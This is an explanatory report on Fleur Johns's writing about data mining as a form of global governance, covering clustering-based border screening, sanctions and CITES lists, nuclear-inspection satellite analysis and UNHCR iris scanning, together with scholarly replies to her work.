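# Fleur Johns on data mining as a mode of global governance

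## How data mining works, and what Johns first said about it (2013 to 2015)

Data mining is the automated search of large datasets for patterns that help people sort, predict or decide. Banks mine payment records for signs of fraud, shops mine purchases to choose their advertising, and border agencies mine travel records to choose whom to question. Some of this is now part of global governance, the steering of conduct across borders by states, international organisations, companies and experts, with or without binding law. The international lawyer Fleur Johns has written about that development since 2013. According to the University of Sydney's page *Professor Fleur Johns*, she is now dean of Sydney Law School, which she rejoined in 2025 after a professorship at UNSW Sydney. She had published several pieces on related questions before her chapter "Data Mining as Global Governance" came out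 in the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* in 2017.

Her interest began with hydropower dams, according to the interview *Encounters in International Law* (Du and Johns, 2026). Johns had joined a study of the Mekong, a river on which tens of millions of people depend. Law could do little for many of the people the dams threatened. In Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, and to a lesser extent in Vietnam, conflicts that might elsewhere have gone to court became disputes about scientific and financial models. She came to see modelling as a form of governance, and her interest in models led her to algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which a computer turns data into a result. She has no training in mathematics or computer science and describes herself as a non-expert who works with people trained in those fields.

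### How a computer sorts records

Much data mining consists of classification or clustering. For classification, an analyst starts with a training set of past examples, such as ten thousand old insurance claims, each of which an investigator has marked as honest or fraudulent. The program searches for a rule that reproduces the marks as closely as possible, then applies that rule to claims that nobody has investigated. In this last step, called pattern recognition, the program assigns new data to a class or group based on regularities in earlier data.

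Clustering does not require records to be marked in advance. The analyst supplies the records and a measure of how far apart any two of them are, and the program groups nearby records into clusters. A person, not the program, then decides what a cluster means, for instance after noticing that most of the known smugglers are in one of them. In one common method, the program guesses a starting point for each cluster, assigns every record to the nearest point, replaces each point with the average of the records assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until no record changes cluster. The average point of a cluster is called its centroid. An agency can then assign a new person to the cluster with the nearest centroid.

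An example invented for this report, not taken from Johns, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a border agency scores each traveller on how late they booked and how much of the fare they paid in cash. Records (1,1) and (2,1) form one cluster, whose centroid, or average, is (1.5,1). Records (8,9) and (9,8) form another, with centroid (8.5,8.5). Smugglers have been found in the second cluster, so officers interview any traveller whose scores are closer to its centroid than to the first. Passenger F scores (4.5,4.5). The agency compares F with the two centroids without including F in either average. The distance from F to the first centroid is the square root of 3² + 3.5², or about 4.61, and the distance to the second is the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.66. F is closer to the first centroid, so officers do not interview F.

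The agency adds another traveller's record, at (5,6). It is nearer to the second centroid, so it joins that cluster and the cluster's average moves towards it.

| | First centroid | Second centroid | F to first | F to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new record | (1.5, 1) | (8.5, 8.5) | 4.61 | 5.66 |
| After the new record | (1.5, 1) | (7.33, 7.67) | 4.61 | 4.25 |

F is now nearer the second cluster and goes to an interview, though nothing about F has changed.

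In *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law*, a short essay for the European Society of International Law, Johns (2014) had this kind of effect in mind when she wrote that data analytics neither needs nor produces a stable profile. A profile in the older sense is a fixed description, such as "young man, one-way ticket, paid in cash", that an officer can write down and a lawyer can object to. She argued that the centroid in cluster analysis and the training set in machine learning are automatically and continually adjusted as data come in. Analysts look for "an intensification or shimmer in the data", a brief coming together of times, places, people and payments that has some mathematical link to past events.

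The claim is right about systems that update themselves, but an agency that calculates its centroids once and then leaves them alone does have a stable profile, even if nobody could put it into words. Small design choices also matter. If the agency in the example had counted F as a member of the first cluster, that centroid would have moved to about (2.5, 2.17), only 3.07 from F, and F would have stayed in that cluster. Whether people drift between groups therefore has to be checked for each system. The example also supports a doubt that Johns came to later. In the interview, Du and Johns discuss why she grew unsure about starting from the algorithm, as much of the literature does, and turned to the flows of data from which algorithms learn. In the example, F changed groups because the data changed, while the sorting rule, "join the nearest average", stayed the same.

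### From "The Deluge" to the list-plus-algorithm

"The Deluge", the first of these pieces, appeared in 2013 in the opening issue of the *London Review of International Law* and concerned the economics of data more than the sorting of people. Johns restated its argument in *We're all data now*, an essay for Oxford University Press's blog. International lawyers had written a good deal about privacy, data protection and cyberwarfare. Meanwhile, bodies such as the World Economic Forum were planning a global data economy in which law would have the modest, technical role of helping to deliver goals that others had already agreed on. Johns replied that the rules on gathering, mining and selling data do more than protect privacy and keep the data moving. They also help to build new forms of economic inequality, which a lawyer concerned only with privacy will miss. She pointed to the offshoring of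 computing work and to companies that gather data for profit at the "bottom of the pyramid", a business term for the world's poorest consumers.

In the blog essay, she also discussed a second group of problems, those that arise when public bodies themselves govern by data mining. Her 2014 essay named the most common arrangement the list-plus-algorithm, which pairs an official list with automated analysis that feeds the list or acts on it. Legal scholars had already examined how data analytics affects privacy, human rights and administrative law, but Johns thought they had said little about the legal form itself. She found it in three fields that otherwise have almost nothing in common.

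Airline screening is the most familiar example. Johns describes taking a flight that a friend had paid for in cash. The friend had meant to come along but changed her plans, and Johns had asked for a special meal. Each detail is innocent, but border software combines such details with names, birth dates, biometric data and itineraries, and groups travellers by how strongly they are associated with past events. Cash, a split booking and certain meals may together draw attention to a passenger. Governments combine this analysis with lists, including the US no-fly list, the UN Security Council's travel bans and WorldCheck, a commercial database that sorts people and businesses into more than a dozen categories of risk. Officers then send passengers to different queues and interviews, and most passengers never learn why. The screening can also serve several purposes at once, as in one US programme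 used to look for terrorists, wanted criminals, sex offenders and immigration violators.

The Security Council's sanctions list, which dates back to Resolution 1267 of October 1999, covered people and organisations with links to Al-Qaida, Usama bin Laden or the Taliban. A state that nominates a name must indicate the nature of the link and the kind of supporting information, which may be intelligence, court findings, media reports or the person's own admissions. According to Johns, this step frequently involves automated analysis, in which programs, often commercial ones, crawl the web and search unstructured public material for associations. The algorithm here supplies information for the list, whereas officers at the airport use list and algorithm side by side.

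Her third case is the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, or CITES. Its member states decide which animals and plants to place in Appendix I or Appendix II, which carry different levels of protection. A proposal typically includes results from species distribution modelling, in which software estimates where a species is present or absent. A listing, in turn, prompts more modelling.

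The evidence for the three cases is uneven. For the sanctions list, Johns cites a handbook of computational methods in counterterrorism but names no listing that turned on an automated search. Her "frequently" is plausible, but the essay does not demonstrate it. On CITES, she says in the blog essay that states act only "in part" on the models; governments still decide by vote. The cases do establish that the same legal form can involve very different amounts of computing.

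### Three legal responses

Johns then asked whether international lawyers already have the tools to deal with this. She considered transparency, the law against discriminatory profiling, and the correction of rules that cover too many or too few people.

Transparency is the remedy with the widest support. Johns calls it a "meta-principle of international legal order", meaning that people affected by a public decision should be able to learn the rule and the reasons behind it. At its best, transparency gives people on a sanctions list the case against them, lets a court check that case, and makes officials more careful because someone will read what they write. It has had some success. In 2008, after litigation, the 1267 sanctions list began to include narrative summaries, which briefly explain why each name is there.

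Johns thinks these summaries deflect inquiry, because they assure the reader that officials know the person but leave out the analysis that brought the person to their attention. In the CITES case, the analysis may be hard to understand even if nobody is hiding it. She cites Joppa and colleagues, who reported in *Science* in 2013 that many people in species modelling could not interpret the original algorithms, let alone understand their implementation in code. The delegates who receive the results are even further removed from the algorithms. Time is another obstacle, because new data may already have superseded the arrangement a list shows.

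These reasons show that disclosure is not enough, but they are weaker as objections to disclosure itself. States could choose to end the secrecy about a sanctions listing, and people can test a system without reading its code. A biologist, for example, can compare a model's predictions with what field workers find. Johns notes that migration advocates have sometimes worked out unpublished lists of "safe" countries of origin from how authorities treated asylum applicants. She also suggests that people might deliberately trigger false alarms to reveal a pattern. Her claim in the blog essay is easier to defend. She says only that it is unclear what transparency should require when a decision is partly automated and draws on public and private sources.

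Johns (2015) sharpened the point the following year in *Global Governance Through the Pairing of List and Algorithm*, which criticized "the endless championing of transparency" in particular. She wrote that lawyers had grown more preoccupied with transparency just as seeing through these devices had become almost impossible. De Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016), in their *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the article, report that she called transparency a "hopeless hope". Her phrase goes further than the cases allow, but the same *Introduction* partly supports her. According to its account of research by de Goede and Sullivan, the UN sanctions list gives speculative allegations a more solid, "objective" format, and by placing local groups side by side it helped create Al Qaeda as a globally coherent phenomenon. If so, seeing the whole list may give a reader more confidence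 in it than the evidence justifies.

The law against discriminatory profiling offers a different kind of protection, because it can prohibit a practice whatever reasons the authorities give. Johns's example is Rosalind Williams Lecraft, a Spanish citizen of African-American descent whom a police officer singled out for an identity check at a railway station. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Spain had violated Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by discriminating against her. Johns also mentions reporting duties and random sampling, in which chance determines whom officers check, so they cannot pick people by appearance.

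Johns objects that there is usually no profile. She argues that analysts acting on a security list mostly look for a temporary combination of data, rather than for people who look like those on the list or share their ethnic traits. Similarly, two endangered species on a CITES list may have little in common except that experts put them through similar analyses. A lawyer looking for the forbidden criterion may find none, or may find one that is no longer in use.

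The objection is sound against that way of proceeding, as passenger F's case shows, because F was not judged against a fixed line. But a court applying discrimination law can also look at results. It can ask how often a system sends members of different groups to an interview, even if the rule changes every night. That question matters here because Johns's list of inputs includes names and meal choices, and both can stand in for religion or ethnic origin. The 2014 essay does not discuss this version of the remedy. The weaknesses of this remedy are that it depends on records the authorities hold and that it helps only groups the law recognises, which do not include people who paid cash, booked late and flew on a Tuesday.

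Lawyers also know how to correct a rule that is over-inclusive, catching people who have nothing to do with its purpose, or under-inclusive, missing people it should catch. Johns lists practical remedies that need no theory of algorithms: clarifying the designers' instructions, adding or removing items in the list or training set, and giving people a way to complain to a person who can review the result.

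Johns doubts that the people who can redraw the line will also see whom it harms and have to answer for it, as the remedy assumes. Designers work to a contract, often on one part of a system, and may care little whether the software recommends products or picks passengers for screening. They leave the effects to "end users", who may not understand the code. Johns draws on the geographer Louise Amoore, who interviewed designers of security software and found that they may keep an element in an algorithm partly because it looks "pretty" on the screen.

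This description is convincing, though it relies on one set of interviews. It is less convincing as a reason to give up on the remedy, because the gap between designers and users is organisational. A government could require the supplier by contract to test for errors, receive complaints and act on them. Johns says only that the capacities are unlikely to coincide, and she does not consider what might change that.

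Deleting the record at (5,6) would be technically easy, and it would move the centroid back and spare F the interview, but that record is about someone else and may be accurate. F could inspect every item the agency holds about F, find no mistake, and have no grounds for complaint. It is also unclear what a correct result would be. A rule can be too wide only for a particular purpose, and a programme that uses the same data to pursue terrorists and immigration violators has more than one purpose.

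### Co-patterners

Johns conceded that data mining may make governments more responsive and direct resources to the areas of greatest need. The blog essay's example is UN Global Pulse, a United Nations initiative that mines digital sources in real time to gauge wellbeing and vulnerability and directs money and attention accordingly. Lists also help states carry out global norms at home, which is good if the norms are good. But she worried that the list-plus-algorithm can create blind spots, encourage passivity and lend legitimacy to domination, even when everyone uses it as intended. She saw versions of it in the distribution of welfare and humanitarian aid and in the deployment of police and soldiers.

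Johns's own proposal starts from what she calls co-patterners, people whose only link is that an analysis has placed them in the same pattern. She compares them to passengers on a flight. Law usually deals with passengers one at a time, each in relation to an institution above them, as an airline's customer, a person crossing a state's border, or the holder of a freedom the state must respect. But occasionally something funny or terrible happens on a flight, and the passengers begin to deal with one another. Johns wondered whether co-patterners might form similar relations, and whether these might one day matter in law as much as relations between fellow citizens.

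The comparison is flawed because passengers can see who is sitting next to them, while F has no means of finding the traveller at (5,6). In their interview, Du and Johns touch on the reason through the French philosopher Louis Althusser's account of how a person becomes a subject of law, in which a police officer calls out "hey you" in the street and someone turns round. Johns observes that digital technologies of governance tend to assemble collectives without any such call. If people don't know that they belong to a group, it is hard for them to act together.

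The 2015 article developed the idea further. According to its abstract, Johns classified the kinds of governance work that the list-plus-algorithm does, and traced how knowledge moves from the list into the algorithm and back. She added nuclear non-proliferation to the fields in which she found it, and wrote that the list-plus-algorithm seemed to be displacing rival legal forms worldwide. Three cases, or even six, are too few to show displacement on that scale. Her more useful contribution was to ask what making this work "public" could mean other than making it transparent. She answered by looking at how these devices bring "peoples, places and things into lawful relation". De Goede and colleagues describe the result as a call to reflect on "our own responsibilities and capacities for association", though there is no institution to answer that call.

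Viljoen (2021) later came closer to naming one in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, which likewise treats data as a relation among people. Viljoen argues that individuals' rights over their own data cannot represent effects on a whole population, let alone address them, and concludes that data production needs public and democratic forms of control. For F, that would mean a body with the authority to ask, on behalf of everyone in the two clusters, which records should count and what should follow from being near them.

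## The 2017 chapter: data mining as a way of governing

"Data Mining as Global Governance" was published in 2017, but AustLII's index of the faculty's working papers, the *2015 University of New South Wales Faculty of Law Research Series*, lists it as number 61 for 2015. Johns's article on the pairing of list and algorithm is number 43 in the same series, so the two pieces come from the same period of her work. This discussion is based on the chapter's title, history and place in the handbook, not its text, so it attributes no definition, example or conclusion to the chapter.

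The title "Data Mining as Global Governance" implies that mining data is itself a way to govern, not just a technique that governing bodies use. The chapter's place in *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017) fits that reading. The bookseller Schweitzer's page for the handbook describes a book in five parts, edited by Roger Brownsword, Eloise Scotford and Karen Yeung. Part III covers the challenges that technology creates for law. Part IV covers regulation, and its second half, "Technology as Regulation", deals with technologies that regulators use as instruments. Johns's chapter, the thirty-second, is in that half and begins on page 776. The editors could instead have placed an international lawyer's chapter in Part III, which includes Rosemary Rayfuse's chapter on public international law and the regulation of emerging technologies.

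A speed bump is a simple case of technology as regulation, since it slows drivers down without a police officer. Some of the neighbouring chapters cover similar cases, such as Lee Bygrave's on "hardwiring" privacy, or building privacy protection into a system's design. But the same group includes a chapter on solar climate engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would act on the atmosphere and not directly on anyone's conduct. The heading is therefore loose, and although it shows that the editors saw data mining as something that regulates, it does not explain how. Data mining usually works less directly than a speed bump, because it produces a score, a ranking or a group that somebody then has to act on.

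### When does informing a decision amount to governing?

Global governance does not require binding law, so advice can be part of it. But if everything that informs a decision counted as governance, a weather forecast would govern the farmers who use it, and the claim in Johns's title would be true of almost any information. It helps to ask how easily the person who receives a result can choose not to follow it, and who can change how the computer produces it. The answers depend on whether the analysis is used as advice to an official, determines which options the official sees, or triggers action automatically.

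Much of international organisations' work with new data is advisory. Madsen, Flyverbom and colleagues (2016), in *Big data*, give examples of analysts using phone logs, web searches and tweets to inform policy, including at UN Global Pulse. Krause Hansen and Porter (2017), in *What do Big Data do in Global Governance?*, mention Global Pulse's measurement of bread prices and a World Bank project that surveys Latin American households by mobile phone. If the figures show a jump in bread prices in one city, it is still a minister who governs, by deciding whether to release grain from the state's reserves, order a second survey or do nothing.

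Officials can come to rely more on the analysis without any change to the software. If they can follow the figures without explanation, but must write a justification for departing from them and take the blame for a mistake, most will follow them. It would be useful to know how often officials depart from the analysis, but a high rate of agreement may simply mean that the analysis is good. Cases in which officials followed a wrong analysis would be better evidence that they defer to it.

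How the result is presented to the official also matters. In the invented border example, Passenger F was only slightly nearer to the second centroid than to the first. An officer who sees only "second cluster", without the two distances, can't tell that F is a borderline case and so has less reason to question the result.

When analysis serves only as advice, the ordinary tools of legal critique still work fairly well. A court or a parliament can ask the official who made the decision for reasons. Citing the figures would not be enough if the law also required the official to weigh other things.

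It is different when the analysis determines which cases the official sees. Suppose 10,000 passengers arrive in a day, the software gives an officer 100 names, and the officer chooses 20 to interview. The officer has discretion over the 100, but nobody considers the other 9,900. Whoever designed the ranking and set the cut-off has decided 99 per cent of the cases. Most passengers would be glad to be left out. But if the software instead listed 100 of 10,000 villages that might need food aid, nobody would consider the other 9,900 villages, and some might be missing only because few people there own phones and so produce little data.

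Krause Hansen and Porter's best example of this is Google's search engine, which handled 91 per cent of searches worldwide in 2011. They write that Google plays a role in global governance when it excludes or marginalises websites, such as those that are probably fraudulent or pornographic and, allegedly, those of its competitors. Searchers can choose freely among the results but are unlikely to choose a site that does not appear. The comparison with an official has limits. Someone who dislikes the results can try other words, which an officer with a fixed list may be unable to do. The owner of a website can also look up its ranking and complain, as some of Google's competitors have done, whereas a passenger or a village has no ranking to look up.

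This second case best supports the claim in Johns's title. The official keeps the legal power to decide, but someone else has settled most of the outcome. The case is also awkward for lawyers, because judicial review usually starts from a decision, and for the 9,900 there is no decision, file or letter. A lawyer would have to challenge the cut-off itself as a rule, and could do so only by knowing that it exists.

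Data mining did not invent the power to set an agenda, since clerks have always chosen which files reach the minister. One could therefore object that data mining is no more a form of government than filing is. The objection has some force, but a minister who misses a file can ask the clerk where it is, while the officer at the border doesn't know which of the 9,900 names to ask about.

An agency could reduce the problem with little extra work by adding some names drawn at random from the people the software left out. Johns mentioned random sampling in 2014 as a protection against discrimination, and here it would also test the software. If one in a hundred of the excluded passengers were a smuggler, a daily sample of 20 would include at least one about 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Over ten days, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. Officers would then have some evidence of what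 the list misses, if their interviews can identify smugglers.

The third case, in which the analysis triggers action by itself, looks the most like government by machine. Krause Hansen and Porter report that insurers were moving towards adjusting premiums in real time according to how the insured person behaves. A driver who brakes hard might immediately pay more, without any employee reviewing the change, and will probably learn to brake more gently. This plainly steers conduct, but it is less clearly global, since an insurance contract may involve only one country. Krause Hansen and Porter also wrote that the direct automated regulation of objects and bodies was still in its early stages.

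Their other example concerns copyright. In the month ending 30 December 2014, Google received requests to remove more than 36 million web addresses from its search results, and it removes almost all the addresses that copyright owners report. Krause Hansen and Porter infer that an algorithm handles the requests. The volume makes this likely, since about 14 requests arrived each second. Spending one minute on each would take 600,000 hours, or 3,750 people working 160 hours each in the month. That would be expensive but possible, so the figures don't prove that the process is automated. Krause Hansen and Porter add that many requests are probably bogus, made to damage competitors or critics, and that some are semi-automated. In such cases, there may be no person who considers the link before its removal is requested or before Google removes it.

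However, Google does not need to look for patterns to remove an address that somebody has named in a complaint. The removals may be automated governance without data mining, as traffic lights are. Evidence that machines now act on their own therefore does not show that data mining is a way of governing. The insurance example supports both claims, because the price depends on what the insurer has learned from past customers' behaviour.

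When a system acts automatically, nobody is there to give reasons at that moment. Legal critique then has to address the rule someone adopted beforehand and the chance to appeal to a person afterwards. An appeal can restore most of what is lost when a link is removed, but it does less for a traveller who has been turned away by a gate and missed a flight.

### Objects, boundaries and the people behind them

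Krause Hansen and Porter write about big data, which they distinguish from conventional data by its volume, variety and velocity. A survey may take months or years to process, whereas a stream of clicks or sensor readings can reach its users almost immediately. Johns's subject, data mining, is slightly different, because an agency can mine a small, old database and a company can store an enormous stream that nobody mines. But all three authors reject the idea that international institutions have merely acquired a better source of information. Krause Hansen and Porter write that the changes are "not just about new data sources for global decision-makers". Johns's *Data, Detection and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* (2017), an article on how international institutions verify facts, associates automation with a redistribution of "the power to govern".

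Krause Hansen and Porter organise their argument around five paradoxes, three of which they take from the legal scholars Neil Richards and Jonathan King. In these three, big data is meant to make the world transparent, but its own methods stay closed; it is meant to identify people in useful ways, but it threatens their identity and privacy; and it is meant to help the weak hold the strong to account, but the strong own the equipment. Krause Hansen and Porter add the other two. The "paradox of objects" is that big data helps people learn and analyse more, but also gives a larger role to computers, sensors and algorithms that can displace human judgement. The "paradox of boundaries" is that big data depends on data moving freely across borders and between organisations, but those who control it put up new barriers to make money or keep power.

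For the first of these, they draw on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that studies people and objects together as parts of one network. It holds that people argue about a new device while it is being built and take it for granted once the arguments are over. Krause Hansen and Porter conclude that a system's apparent independence can hide the power of those who built it, can recalibrate it or can put its results to new uses.

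Some of their figures are weak evidence of independence. They report that bots, programs that act without a person at the keyboard, carried 61.5 per cent of internet traffic in 2013, and that since 2008 there have been more things connected to the internet than people on earth. These figures measure activity rather than control: a bot that copies web pages for a search index, for example, does not take a decision away from anyone.

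The argument about hidden power is better, and it helps with the question of when data mining governs. In the border example, the system is independent of the officer, who cannot change the cut-off, but not of the person who set it, who can. Saying that "the algorithm governs" is therefore misleading, because people are governing through it from further away. Johns made a related point in 2014 about the distance between the designers of security software and its users. Krause Hansen and Porter add the owners of the system and the data, who may be neither designers nor users.

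It was uncertain how global all this was. Krause Hansen and Porter caution that only about 17 per cent of internet traffic crossed borders, and that an estimated 16 per cent of Facebook friends lived in different countries. They think such figures understate how global it was, because a company can apply what it learns in one market to another, and in 2010 Google earned 52 per cent of its revenue outside its home market. This is a reasonable correction, but it mainly shows the international reach of companies. The public bodies in their examples, such as central banks and the World Bank, mostly used new data for work they were already doing.

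The discussion of the second paradox turns to conflicts over who controls data. During an Ebola outbreak, phone companies' call records could help epidemiologists track the disease, since they include the time and place of each call. To get the records, epidemiologists must first deal with national and international rules and with whoever holds the data. A refusal at that stage affects the response before there is any analysis to advise an official, so control over data can matter even where data mining only informs decisions.

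States build some of the barriers. Krause Hansen and Porter name China, Russia and Turkey among the states that exclude Google and other internet companies, and report that other countries require companies to store data locally or favour local firms in public purchasing. Companies also build barriers through intellectual property, secret code and terms of use. Krause Hansen and Porter cite an estimate by the company Open Text that less than two per cent of online material is publicly accessible. Open Text's own page counts, 65 billion public pages against 27 trillion others, would put the share at about a quarter of one per cent. As they note, the company specialises in managing material that is not public, so the estimate is best treated as a rough one from an interested party.

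Krause Hansen and Porter's account also casts doubt on consent, a legal remedy that was not among the three Johns examined in 2014. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines that reflected a "notice and consent" approach. A collector of data had to obtain the person's explicit agreement, use the data only for the stated purpose and then destroy it. By one estimate they cite, reading every privacy policy on only the best-known websites would take a person over 30 days a year. Even a patient reader could not agree to uses that nobody had yet thought of, and finding such uses is much of the point of data mining. Reformers therefore proposed relying less on consent and more on the accountability of those who use the data, who would have to protect privacy and show that the benefits justify the harms. This is more realistic,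 but it leaves open who weighs the benefits against the harms. If the company that profits from the data does so, people lose a weak form of control over their data and gain little in return.

Krause Hansen and Porter differ from Johns mainly in what they want to explain. They ask how power works across borders once objects play a larger part in it, and their article treats law mostly as one way to open or close access to data. Johns asks what happens to law itself, including who can take part in establishing facts and how others can contest them. Their views on the economics of data are close, however. Johns had argued in 2013 that the rules on gathering and selling data help to create inequality, and Krause Hansen and Porter's account of intellectual property and terms of use shows some ways this could happen.

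They are also more hopeful than Johns's early essays about what people can do with the technology themselves. Among their examples are citizens who link environmental sensors to their phones to detect toxic emissions, and websites that collect reports of bribes to show where corruption is common. Some shoppers trade loyalty cards so that shops cannot tell who bought what. These shoppers resemble the co-patterners whom Johns hoped might act together, and their trades make the pattern unreliable. They can do this because, unlike passenger F, they know which shop keeps the records and can meet other people who hold its card.

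## Nuclear inspection and refugee counts: the case studies of 2017 and the replies

Johns published *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* in the *American Journal of International Law* in May 2017. The article examines two institutions that have to establish facts somebody may want to hide, and that had begun to use automated analysis to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) registers refugees and distributes aid, and refugees may have to look into a scanner to receive it. In August 2017 the journal's online companion, *AJIL Unbound*, published five replies.

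Johns calls the work of detecting and verifying facts about the world "sensing practice". Examples include an inspector walking through a plant, a clerk counting heads and a program comparing two photographs. In *Introduction to Symposium on Fleur Johns*, his preface to the replies, Maks Del Mar poses the main questions: who does the sensing, what counts as information, and what happens to law when a machine replaces human contact?

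The "redistribution of the sensible" adapts a phrase of the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, for whom "sensible" means what people can perceive. Rancière argued that every social order includes a shared sense of what there is to see and hear, and that this also assigns people their places, so that some count as speakers and others do not. For example, if a court began to accept only satellite measurements as proof of deforestation, a farmer who had watched the trees fall would lose his standing as a witness. Johns argues that international law needs some common picture of the world to keep its authority. In her view, that picture has always been unequal, and automated analysis may make it harder to share and to challenge.

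### Inspectors and satellite images

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors check the accounts against what they find. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 40 should hold 110. If the inspectors measure 107, somebody has to explain the missing three kilograms.

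Johns describes the inspectors as "specially anointed" experts who rely on trained intuition and bearing as well as on measurement. Their work could be dramatic, as in 1991, when inspectors and Iraqi officials faced each other in a Baghdad car park. The inspected state could also contest the work fairly easily, because it had supplied the figures, knew the inspectors' names and could argue with them on the spot.

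The method was weak because it mostly tested what a state had chosen to declare, and Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the IAEA began in the early 1990s to rely less on routine accounting and to plan its checks around an analysis of each state's whole nuclear profile. A 1997 protocol gave the agency wider access to sites and information in the states that accepted it.

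Satellite images became useful at about the same time. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) note that the first civilian earth-observation satellite, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 metres, and that a satellite launched in 1999 reached one metre. Each pixel in the older images covered 6,400 square metres, a little less than a football pitch, while an analyst could make out a building in the newer ones. Johns reports that 1,419 satellites were operating by June 2016, many of them commercial.

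People cannot look closely at so many pictures, so analysts use software to find changes. In one approach, the program groups neighbouring points of similar colour and texture into "objects", does the same for a later image of the same place, and reports objects that have appeared, vanished or changed. Johns stresses that even the decision about what counts as an object is automated. That decision can affect what is reported. In an invented example, the owners of a 1,000-square-metre warehouse add a 100-square-metre workshop. If the software treats the two roofs as one object, it has grown by 10 per cent, and a program set to report only changes above 15 per cent reports nothing. If the software treats the workshop as a separate object, it reports a new building.

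Influence therefore passes to people few diplomats have heard of, such as image analysts and the researchers Johns mentions at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. She expects the public will rarely learn how particular data led to a particular action. Gavin Sullivan, in *"Taking on the Technicalities" of International Law*, goes further, writing that data mining is quietly replacing the inspectors, with no need for a human in the loop.

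That claim is too strong because, as Anne Alexander (2017) points out in *Reflections on sensing practice and power*, satellite data need many acts of interpretation before a wider audience can understand them, and IAEA officials still have to persuade others that they are right. A picture of a roof does not show what is underneath, so it is often a reason to send an inspector. Johns herself cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who wanted the agency to keep both inspection and remotely gathered intelligence, but separate from each other.

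States can also attack the policy of using an algorithm that they cannot check. When the IAEA's board reviewed the new approach in September 2013, some member states gave what Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls a "decidedly vitriolic response."

Grégoire Mallard (2017), in *Rules and Monitoring Systems*, thinks that Johns looks too much at the IAEA and too little at the powerful states it depends on for information. In the late 1970s American intelligence knew that Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. The Carter administration was about to alert the agency's head, but changed its mind after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan as an ally. Successive administrations kept the agency uninformed for more than a decade. Later they passed on evidence that incriminated Iran and left out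 Pakistan's leaders.

This is the most important factual addition in the symposium because it changes what automated analysis is compared with. The IAEA's alternative was to rely on both its own inspectors and tips from governments that chose what to share. Commercial images, with software to search them, may give the agency some independence from those governments, although it then depends on the companies that sell the images. Johns could easily accept this point, since it describes another redistribution of the power to establish facts, though one she would have less reason to regret.

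### Headcounts and iris scans

The article's second case begins in 2002 at the Takhta Baig repatriation centre near Peshawar, Pakistan. A woman whom Johns calls Amena asks UNHCR for help to return to Afghanistan. A camera photographs one of her eyes, and an alarm sounds on a computer. Officials tell her she has already had assistance that year and refuse her request. She admits she has applied several times, under pressure from her family, and leaves.

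Johns wrote up the scene herself, citing UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002). "Recyclers" was the agency's word for people who claimed aid more than once. They stood to gain little. According to UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2002), a briefing note from the same week, each returning person received $5 to $30 for transport, depending on distance, and a kit that included a plastic tarpaulin and soap.

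Johns describes the older way of counting refugees through two UNHCR handbooks for field staff, a 1994 handbook on registration and a 1997 handbook on distributing supplies. In her reading, the handbooks expected staff to use good sense, negotiate with refugees and their leaders, and accept that the numbers would be uncertain, so a family could argue its case to someone who had some discretion.

The handbooks are instructions, however, and may make the practice look better than it was. Johns cites a 1992 article by Barbara Harrell-Bond, Eftihia Voutira and Mark Leopold, who found that aid agencies tended to disbelieve refugees' estimates of their numbers and often carried out counts on the assumption that "refugees always lie". If so, the scanner automated a distrust that agencies already had, rather than replacing a trusting relationship.

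An iris scanner converts the texture of the iris into a string of digits and compares it with the strings stored from earlier applicants. If two are similar enough, the system reports a match. The refugee cannot inspect the earlier record, and the official has little reason to doubt the match. Satellite analysis mostly selects what officials will look at, whereas an iris match comes close to determining their decision. Del Mar quotes the belief that "the machine can't make a mistake" and calls it common and naive.

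By October 2003 UNHCR had tested more than 200,000 returning Afghans. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons (an invented figure) and compares each newcomer with everyone tested before. The last of the 200,000 would face about a 2 per cent chance of a false match, and there would be about 2,000 false matches in all. Johns cites Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, who criticised UNHCR for not disclosing this risk and for having no procedure to find and correct such errors. UNHCR had also made the data anonymous, which protects refugees if the records leak but leaves officials no name to check when they want to know whether the earlier record belongs to somebody else.

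Amena's case fits Johns's wider argument about data mining less well than the nuclear case does. The scanner checks whether she has been there before, a question with a correct answer. It does not find a new pattern or place her in a shifting group, as the border system did with Passenger F. In 2014, Johns doubted legal remedies largely because there was no stable profile or correct result. Here there is a correct result, so a right to a second check would have a clear meaning.

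Elspeth Guild, in *The Right to Dignity of Refugees*, believes the answer lies in rights of this kind. She accepts Johns's description and draws six changes from it. The refugee's body becomes a source of data, and machines come between refugees and officials. The categories used to sort people become more rigid. Dealings with refugees turn into transactions about data. One brief scan creates lasting knowledge, and others may use it to draw connections that the refugee never hears about. Finally, people lose sight of the uncertainty in the technology, so the agency can dismiss any objection the refugee raises.

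Johns writes of redistribution, but Guild writes of "catastrophic dehumanization". Guild argues that human rights rest on dignity, and that dignity requires the law to treat each refugee as a person with claims of her own, not as part of a "mass". She also traces the agency's power to a cause outside the technology, which is that states bar refugees from working and so leave them dependent on whoever feeds them.

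The argument is persuasive about dependence, since a refugee with wages could turn down a $30 grant. It is less clear about the mass, because an iris scan is about as individual as a check can be. The trouble at Takhta Baig was that the system recognised one particular woman and nobody had to listen to her. Johns could repeat her older objection that focusing on individual privacy misses wider shifts in power, but that would not help someone the scanner had wrongly matched.

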